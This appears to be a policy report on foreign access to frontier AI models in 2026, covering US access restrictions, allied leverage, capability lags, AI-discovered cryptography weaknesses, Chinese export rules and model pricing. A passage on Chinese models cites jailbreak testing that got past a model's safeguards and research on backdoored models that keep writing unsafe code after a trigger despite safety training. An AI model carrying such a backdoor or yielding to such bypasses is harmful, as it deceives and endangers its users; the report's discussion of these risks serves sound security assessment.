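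This is a good reason to refuse an unconditional guarantee, but it doesn't justify keeping the conditions secret or changing them from month to month. Helberg's concern for friends and partners can also support earlier access, since their banks and hospitals need a head start on repairs too. Delaying the British institute's access is particularly hard to defend on these grounds, since its job is to find dangers that the Americans may have missed.

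Allied governments mostly argue that they need access because they depend on advanced models. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, told the Associated Press that losing access to them could put Europe or Canada "in an extremely vulnerable position". Macron's warning about the value of American companies applies the same argument to the sellers, because customers will pay less for a service that may disappear.

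Suppose a hospital group gains €1 million a year from a hosted model, and suddenly losing access would cost it €5 million in emergency work. If it sees a 10% chance of losing access each year, the expected cost is €500,000 a year, half of what it gains. If six months' notice would cut the cost of switching from €5 million to €1 million, the expected cost falls to €100,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a modest guarantee could greatly benefit allies.

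Such a guarantee might cover only models already in use, so the United States could offer it without promising anyone its next model. It might also include notice before withdrawal and an exemption for vetted hospitals, utilities and government testers. Officials would still want an exception for emergencies, but they evidently regarded June 12 as one, and a guarantee with an exception that broad would provide little protection. As a remedy, Kerry wants Congress to pass a law that makes American reviews of models more orderly and transparent, and the administration to work with allies through the existing network of AI safety institutes.

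### What allies can offer or withhold

The allies' main strength is in hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, Germany produces precision parts, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory. Asia Times notes that Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the AI stack, and says they joined Pax Silica partly to keep the Trump administration happy.

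Withholding any of this would be a clumsy way to get a model. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports to get Mythos, chipmakers would struggle to expand, which would eventually hurt Anthropic and OpenAI. But factories would keep using their existing machines, ASML would lose sales, and European data centres would also get fewer chips. The US government can cut off a hosted model in an afternoon, with far less harm to itself. The Dutch government could more credibly bargain over its cooperation against China, because American chip controls depend on its help and it can choose how much to give.

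Allies may gain more access through offers than through threats. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a platform that would verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The proposal responds to American fears that chips will end up in China. A similar offer for models might include vetted staff and logs open to inspection. Investors from Japan, Singapore and the Emirates may also contribute to a proposed Pax Silica fund. Britain can offer its testers, who work for what Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government AI body. The reports don't explain why the White House relented in October, but the institute's usefulness to American companies may have helped.

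Governments can also threaten to take their business elsewhere. Macron held a call with China's president, Xi Jinping, before the summit. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw it as an attempt to "play China off of the U.S." and gain some leverage. Such a threat depends on having good alternatives, and France can't quickly replace either American models or Chinese minerals. Cohere's head of government affairs, A.J. Bhadelia, told Axios that governments were concluding it was more practical to join Pax Silica, use American AI where they could and "build around what we can't".

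The allies would have more bargaining power together, but under Pax Silica the United States makes separate agreements with each partner according to what that partner supplies. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean calls this arrangement "hub-and-spoke" and considers its flexibility an advantage, but warns that the initiative will suffer if partners see no clear benefits. Separate agreements are a drawback for partners that want access to models, because the Dutch negotiate over lithography and the Emiratis over capital, and neither can bargain with what the other has. The San Francisco Declaration gave ten governments a chance to trade tighter protection of technology for notice or access. The signers agreed to the protection, but the published accounts mention neither notice nor access in return.

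## How far restricted models are ahead

An ally that waits for a restricted model loses little if the models it can already use are nearly as good. In late 2026, they were close on most tasks. By one December estimate, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. But developers have stronger unreleased models, and they block some dangerous skills in the versions they sell to the public.

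### Unreleased models

One way to measure the lead of unreleased models is to count the days between a model's first outside use and its general release. US officials got access to GPT-5.6 about six weeks before ordinary customers. Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for general use, came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both figures understate the developers' own lead, because their staff used the models before any outsider did.

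To find out how much better an unreleased model is, someone has to test it alongside a public one, because the waiting time doesn't show the difference. Britain's AI Security Institute did this in April. In its simulated attack, Mythos Preview got 38% further on average than Claude Opus 4.6, but the test covered only one kind of task, and the attack's steps differ in difficulty. Such comparisons also require the developer to give testers early access, which the White House discouraged for the British institute until October.

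### The same model with and without safeguards

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so they should perform almost equally well on a translation or an ordinary programming job. They differ only when Fable's safeguards are triggered. OpenAI divided access in a similar way in September. It planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but judged that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, so at first it let only trusted testers use the strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

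General benchmarks barely measure this difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks. When safeguards divert a question to a weaker model, that model's answer counts toward the score. The public version's score therefore reflects what it loses to its safeguards only on the test questions, few of which involve dangerous requests such as help attacking a power grid.

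The gap between restricted and generally available models depends mainly on what users are permitted to do, so months are the wrong unit for measuring it. A Fable customer who waits a year will have a better model that still blocks much the same requests, while a security team that gets Anthropic's approval to use Mythos closes most of the gap at once.

### Closed and open-weight models

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla reports that, by Epoch's figures, open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of eight points, or about four months, but that the gap on September 1 was only five points. If points accumulate steadily, five points equal about two and a half months.

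In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the writer and AI researcher Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

| Estimate | Date | Open-weight lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | September 2026 | About 4 months | Combined benchmark scores |
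| Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Length of tasks that models can finish |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | When closed models reached the same score |
| Raschka, Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days | When closed models reached the same score |

Counting back 177 days from December 3 gives June 9, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, and counting back 93 days gives September 1. If Raschka counted this way, Ergo had roughly matched Fable 5's score and Kimi had passed it. Anyone in the world could then download a model about as good overall, less than six months after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5. That is weak evidence about the model's hacking ability, which was what worried the department.

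The lag depends a good deal on when it is measured. It grows until a strong open-weight model comes out and then drops, so an estimate made the week after a release shows a smaller lag than one made the week before. The choice of test matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of all periods, because every benchmark suits models of a particular era. Once two models answer nearly everything correctly on an old test, they look equal, even if one can do a week-long task that the other can't.

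### What a delay costs

Measuring task length avoids part of that problem because it has no maximum score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely software. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

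If time horizons double steadily every 3.6 months, someone *d* months behind uses models whose time horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(d/3.6). A three-month delay gives a factor of about 1.8, and ENISA's 156-day (5.1-month) wait for a Mythos model gives about 2.7.

A constant delay keeps this ratio constant, but the difference in hours doubles along with everything else:

| | Best public models | Three months behind | Difference | 5.1 months behind | Difference |
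|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 15 hours | 12 hours | 10 hours | 17 hours |
| March 2027, if the trend holds | 54 hours | 30 hours | 24 hours | 20 hours | 34 hours |
| June 2027, if the trend holds | 108 hours | 61 hours | 47 hours | 40 hours | 68 hours |

In the last row, a customer three months behind has a model whose task length is more than a working week shorter than the leading model's, although the delay is the same as in November. Whether that matters depends on the customer's work. Mozilla finds that either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours, so a hospital that mainly wants letters drafted would notice no difference. The gap might matter a great deal to a security team searching for an undiscovered flaw.

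The result depends on the doubling time. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and growth from there to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, though METR changed its tasks in between. At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 during ENISA's wait. Mozilla's fit to METR data gives closed models a doubling time of 5.5 months, which lowers the factor to 1.9.

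The formula also assumes that someone waiting for access uses models exactly *d* months old, which was never true of ENISA. It could use any model on general sale while it waited, including Fable 5 from July, and in September it received Mythos 5, which was then 93 days old. The factor for that model is 1.8, a fairer estimate of how far behind the agency was once it had access. The formula may understate the loss for the spring, when the public had nothing like Mythos for security work.

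Progress also comes in releases rather than smoothly, so a user who waits a month may miss nothing or an entire generation. The horizon describes software tasks at a 50% success rate. A bank that needs the right answer 99 times in 100 can rely on either model only for much shorter tasks, and the same doubling time may not hold for medicine or law.

The leads can add up. The US government had GPT-5.6 about 43 days before the public. If an open-weight model takes another 93 days to match it, a user who relies on open weights is about 136 days behind the government, a factor of about 2.4 at METR's pace.

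### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, in separate tests, had used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the US government and worked closely with it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

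Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to seriously weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Publishing these results endangered nobody because no working system depended on HAWK or the shortened AES, but the later findings concern algorithms that people use now.

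News of them spread in stages:

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | The companies reported the weaknesses | The US government |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources | The companies concerned |
| December 2 | US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries | The public, without details |
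| December 3 | Britain confirmed a new and valid discovery | The public, without details |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings were theirs | The public, without details |

On December 2, the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. Robinson (2026), in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*, points out that the agency's joint statement that day with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, named no company. At least one private company had been briefed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post about the briefing by the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. He advised people to assume that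 the problem affected RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods that browsers and servers use to agree on keys and prove their identity.

Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on December 3 that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. It is not known when Britain was told.

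This happened within months of Britain's AI Security Institute being refused early access to new models. The NCSC didn't need access to a model because its partner could pass on the result. Britain got the information through an old intelligence relationship of a kind most countries don't have. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australia's agency joined the American and British ones in urging a faster transition. Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission said it shared the Americans' concern, and that German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines. It is unclear whether Washington had told either of them which algorithms were weak.

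### What other countries could do

Countries that weren't told about the weaknesses could still switch to post-quantum encryption, because its standards are public and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect them. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. People anywhere who use well-maintained browsers and phones will get much of the protection through automatic updates. For everything else, NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends building systems that let their owners replace one algorithm with another, which is useful whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

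These countries had no way to decide what to replace first. Outsiders had to guess at the discovery from clues, which Soghoian (2026) collects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that it might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to carry out. If both are right, a finance ministry could leave its RSA systems until later, but it would be taking that risk on the basis of two blog posts. Replacing everything quickly would avoid the risk, but Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more and can take important systems down.

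Foreign governments also have to consider that the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, knew about the weaknesses before they did. The NSA warned in its notice that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and it may have had weeks or months to consider doing the same. Nothing public shows that it used the findings this way, and Soghoian notes that only people with classified access know whether it had already found the weaknesses itself.

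A country could also look for the weaknesses on its own. It would have the advantage of knowing that they exist and roughly where to look. But unless it had its own developer near the frontier, it would have to use models weaker than the unreleased ones that found them. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards to stop customers from using their commercial models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

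Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who say the NSA has proposed security clearances for sensitive AI-powered cryptography work and a "first look" at significant results. One of them said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work once it was classified. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

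Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The companies made a milder version of this argument in their joint statement. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That figure somewhat understates the NSA's lead, because it measures the lag behind released models, and the unreleased models that made the discovery are further ahead. Still, the secret can't last much longer than the lead it depends on. Even a few months could help if banks and governments use them to replace their encryption, though most can't finish in that time. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

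### Is the gap widening?

Measured in months, there is little sign that the lead is growing. Epoch's five-point gap in September was below its average of eight. Mozilla finds that open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months against 5.5. At the closed models' rate, the lag of 4.4 months equals 0.8 of a doubling (4.4 ÷ 5.5), which gives Mozilla's estimate of a 1.74-fold lead in task length. If both rates held, open models would gain 0.075 of a doubling each month and draw level in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027.

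That forecast depends almost entirely on the 5.5-month doubling time for closed models. If the length of tasks they can complete instead doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's newer estimate suggests for the best public models, they are improving slightly faster than open models, and their lead in task length would grow by about a fifth a year. The two estimates come from different sets of models and tasks, so neither forecast is very reliable. The evidence is too thin to establish even whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

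Restricted models have also reached the public quickly. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone within two weeks of its limited launch, and by October a European security team could apply for Mythos. A restriction of weeks does little lasting harm to a country whose companies take a year to adopt a new model.

The case for a widening gap is stronger in the few areas that governments consider most dangerous. In those areas, how far foreign users are behind the frontier depends on what they are permitted to use, and catching up on general benchmarks doesn't narrow the gap. In July anyone could read how Mythos Preview had attacked a cipher. By December the companies were withholding their methods and blocking customers from similar work. According to Reuters' sources, the companies had also stopped much of this work themselves at the government's request.

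## China's models as an alternative, and Beijing's limits on them

Customers who cannot get an American model, or who fear losing access to one, can turn to Chinese developers, which publish the strongest downloadable models. In late 2026 these were about three months behind the best closed models. The Chinese government still lets developers publish their models, but since October 16 it has required them to register certain transfers of AI technology abroad, and it has proposed export licences for the most advanced models.

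### Open weights and closed flagships

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model can take in a million tokens at once and shares a base with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The two models differ mainly in post-training, the later stage of training for particular skills. Moonshot offered hosted access immediately and published the weights on November 4.

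Moonshot has several Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. DeepSeek published the full weights of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comes close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

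Other Chinese flagships are closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, and Bloomberg reported that the company claimed the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's in performance. Alibaba can end a foreign customer's access to Qwen4-Max within hours, and the Chinese government could order it to, which leaves the customer in much the same position as a customer of Claude. Alibaba had published a downloadable version of an earlier flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but customers who built on it cannot count on downloading its successors.

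### What a downloaded model still needs

Neither Moonshot nor Beijing can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro from people who have already downloaded it, but anyone who has a copy needs a good deal of equipment to run it. If a ministry stores each parameter of a model of K3's size in four bits, or half a byte, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes (2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes). An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry needs at least ten of them to hold the model. In practice it would probably buy two standard servers with eight chips each, because users' conversations take up memory too. K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all of them have to be in memory.

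Two such servers draw up to about 20 kilowatts, or nearly 180,000 kilowatt-hours over a year at full load, not counting cooling. The ministry also needs engineers who can spread a model across servers, keep intruders out and test every change. Customers of a hosted model pay the provider to do all this.

The need for chips gives Washington some influence even over Chinese models. A Malaysian ministry that wants H200s to run Kimi needs a US licence to import them. It could instead buy from Huawei, which markets DeepSeek's models to African and Latin American customers, according to RUSI. Very large projects might then need Beijing's permission. The October proposals would require a licence to export a complete computing centre with 10,000 or more AI chips, as the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* explains (荣, 2026).

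If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, foreign users would keep the ones they had but get no new ones. METR estimates that the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). A country could retrain its old model on local languages or laws, but it would need something like a frontier developer's computing power and staff to match a new generation.

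### Moonshot's restriction for everyone

Because Moonshot was publishing the weights, it could not divide its customers as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, and it tried to make the model itself less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

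The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points), probably because writing an attack draws on ordinary programming and debugging, which Moonshot was trying to improve at the same time. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the missing material back in, though this would be easier for a state intelligence service than for a lone criminal.

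The restriction needs no country list or identity check. A hospital's security team in Nairobi gets the same file as a bank in New York. This is fairer than a system of trusted partners, but it also makes the model less useful to defenders who want to test their own networks. Moonshot explained frankly how it measured and reduced the skill, which Maier calls unusual for a model launch.

Moonshot announced the cut eight days after Beijing proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The company had probably decided earlier, since changing a model's training takes longer than eight days. But it may have known about the proposal in advance, because the commerce ministry had consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a state broadcaster's transcript of the ministry's answers.

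### The rules in force

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Officials have revised it several times since 2001. In 2020 they added the kind of recommendation technology behind TikTok, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app. The July 2025 version, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added battery manufacturing.

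The draft of October 16, 2026 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. While officials prepare the final version, companies must register before they export anything on the draft list. The announcement by 商务部 (2026), China's commerce ministry, applies this duty to selling a technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take over its owner. Exporters must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The duty also covers deals that were still under way on October 16.

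Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Their models were already in use around the world, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, so the registrations did not open a new market. But the registrations and Moonshot's release of its weights on November 4 are good evidence that the system was not delaying publication that autumn.

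Beijing has been much stricter with companies that try to leave. Manus, a start-up known for an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal. In August Manus announced that it was independent again. New rules on outbound investment also took effect on July 1. A foreign company therefore can't rely on buying a Chinese-founded developer to secure its supply of models, even if the developer has moved abroad.

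### What the October draft would change

According to 荣, the draft would restrict any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The compute threshold is the same as in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The ranking test is awkward for developers because a model's rank depends on what competitors release. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has fewer, but 荣 places it in the top ten.

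How a foreign customer could use a restricted model would depend mainly on where the weights go. The ministry's explanation, reported for Xinhua by 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, implies the following for a hospital in Germany.

| How the hospital uses the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
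| By downloading weights published in future | The developer gets a licence more or less automatically |
| From the developer's own data centre in Europe | The developer can get an automatic licence |
| As an unpublished model on the hospital's own servers | The developer needs an ordinary licence |

This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from hosted access. Beijing would control transfers of the model itself but not restrict hosted access. That approach is closer to the ordinary meaning of "export" and protects Chinese companies' foreign sales. The hospital's most secure option, a closed model on its own servers, would therefore be the one most likely to need Beijing's consent.

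China would ban some exports altogether, including the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive class of national data and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Few foreign customers would have expected to buy these. A separate entry would require a licence to export technology for finding software flaws with AI. Any model that is good at programming can find some flaws, so how many models this covers will depend largely on how officials apply it.

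Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry cites misuse and loss of control as its reasons and denies targeting any particular country. The draft is more open than Washington's review framework because it contains numerical thresholds and the public had until November 15 to comment. But officials can make licensing less automatic without a new law. Through registration, they also learn about a planned release in advance, which is the only time they can stop it.

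### Reports of tighter limits

In July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks, two of whom said the discussions covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who may fund start-ups. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Claude Mythos against China.

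The October draft is milder than this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) interprets it as a way to let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing watches sensitive transfers more closely. The stricter ideas may still return. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed that developers file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for advanced ones. Developers would have to withhold the most sensitive models from the public or offer them only within China. The proposal had no legal force, but an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

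Controls on researchers are harder to document. The Straits Times has reported that China is extending travel curbs to leading AI specialists at private firms, and press reports in 2025 said DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. If such curbs are widespread, a foreign government that runs a Chinese model will find it harder to hire the people who know the model best.

China also has reasons to keep publishing. On July 17, nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would help other countries develop AI and promote its open-source models. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) contrasts this offer with Beijing's tightening control of its best technology. The commerce ministry has since promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. This resembles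 the American idea of trusted partners, except that countries can join the organisation openly.

### Who uses Chinese models abroad

Singapore's national AI programme develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions used American models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 the programme released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen was a good starting point for the region because Alibaba had trained it on 119 languages and dialects. A month after that release, Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration, evidently seeing no contradiction in cooperating with the United States on chips while building on a Chinese model.

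American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. RUSI notes that Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. But download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated tests may download the same model hundreds of times, while a bank may serve a million customers with a model it downloaded once.

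In January 2026, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave these three off their lists of supported countries, so the figures suggest that excluded users do move to a Chinese substitute. They are weaker evidence about places like Germany or Kenya, where people can choose. Microsoft also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, which probably has more to do with its price and marketing than with exclusion.

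The effect of the June 2026 cut-off is hard to isolate, because it lasted only 18 days and most customers could switch to an older Claude model. In July, Moonshot also released Kimi K3, which drew worldwide attention for its performance and low cost. A move towards Chinese models that summer could therefore reflect price, quality or fear of another American order. The best test would be to compare foreign customers with American ones, since both could buy K3 but foreigners had more reason to fear another order.

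### American efforts to limit Chinese models

Federal and state governments in the US restrict their own use of Chinese AI more than private use. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and other states and several federal bodies followed. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress that June, would bar federal agencies from using AI developed in China and three other countries. Most of the early bans covered DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China. They did not stop private companies from downloading the model's weights.

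Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes several broader measures officials have considered. In 2025 they weighed an executive order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Few cloud companies would offer such a guarantee for a model they had not trained. The order could also affect other countries. For example, a Kenyan firm that runs Qwen on an American cloud would lose the service if the provider dropped the model everywhere.

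The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List. That list mainly restricts exports to listed companies, so listing Moonshot would do more to deprive it of American technology than to stop people from downloading its Kimi models. A third proposal was a nonbinding official notice advising against Chinese models, which might influence cautious buyers such as banks.

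The August review framework, which is voluntary and exempts open models, does not address Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that this could give Chinese companies a "boost, which is probably not what they want." Officials have complained more loudly about distillation and may use it to justify one of the other measures.

### Security and censorship

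The best-known official test of Chinese models is also American. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. There is reason for caution because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, but other laboratories could download the same weights and repeat the tests.

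Running a Chinese model on one's own servers keeps the data out of China, which answers the most common objection, but it does not remove faults in the model's weights. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the software was for a factory system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this could be an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. A company in São Paulo would have no obvious reason to test for such a fault.

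Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove some of its censorship, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025. Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model trained to write unsafe code after a particular cue could keep doing so after safety training. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted such a backdoor. A closed American model could also contain one, and outsiders would be even less likely to find it. The risk depends on how the model is used. It is small for a hospital that drafts appointment letters with Qwen, but an education ministry that uses it to write history textbooks should worry about censorship.

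These tests covered models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material suggests that one Chinese developer has begun to take misuse more seriously.

### Western open weights

Buyers who don't want to take any of these risks can still download a capable model. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a single eight-chip server, so Large 4 needs about half as much hardware as a model of K3's size.

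Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1 and promotes it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Raschka found that Ergo was 84 days further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was, so a customer who avoids Chinese weights gives up about that much progress. Many hospitals and ministries would find that delay acceptable in exchange for fewer political complications, but it matters more to a software company whose competitors use Kimi.

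## What frontier AI costs in poorer countries

People in India and Kenya can buy access to the leading closed models because both countries are on the developers' lists of supported countries, but they mostly pay the same dollar prices as Germans out of much lower incomes. A $20 monthly subscription costs less than half a percent of the average monthly income in Germany and about a tenth of the average in India or Kenya. OpenAI sells a cheaper plan in India, but it excludes the company's best model.

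### Current prices

Developers charge businesses by the token, which averages three or four characters in English. They charge less for input (the text a customer sends) than for output (the model's answers). The table draws on the price pages of Anthropic (*Claude Fable 5.2*) and OpenAI (*Flagship models*).

| Model | Who can use it | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
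| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any customer in a supported country | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Any customer in a supported country | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Any customer in a supported country | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved users | $20 | $100 |

Individuals usually pay by the month. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists US prices of $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. Kimi, Moonshot's service for its open-weight models, charges $19, $39, $99 or $199 a month, so a Kenyan who subscribes directly saves almost nothing by choosing a Chinese provider. Open weights lower the price mainly by letting other companies host the same model.

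The cheaper subscriptions often leave out the best model. According to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), ChatGPT users in October needed a business plan or a Pro plan, which by then started at $100 a month, to get GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro plan, which cost $20 in the United States in 2025.

### One API price, several consumer prices

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a token discount for poorer countries on its price page. The only geographic adjustment listed is a 10% surcharge, which OpenAI adds for processing data in a chosen region and Anthropic adds for processing it only in the United States.

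The companies don't explain why their API prices are the same everywhere, but there are two likely reasons. Answering a prompt takes the same chips and electricity wherever the user is. And if tokens were cheaper in India, a German company could buy them through an Indian account or reseller. Personal subscriptions are harder to resell because they have usage limits and are tied to a local payment method.

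India was the first country to get a cheaper plan. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go there in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, which is about $4.40 at ₹90 to the dollar (roughly the rate at the end of 2025) and 45% below the US price. OpenAI lowered the price only of this plan, its most basic. TelecomTalk gives the Indian prices of Plus and Pro at the time as ₹1,999 and ₹19,900, or about $22 and $221. These are slightly more than Americans paid, probably because advertised prices in India normally include the 18% sales tax.

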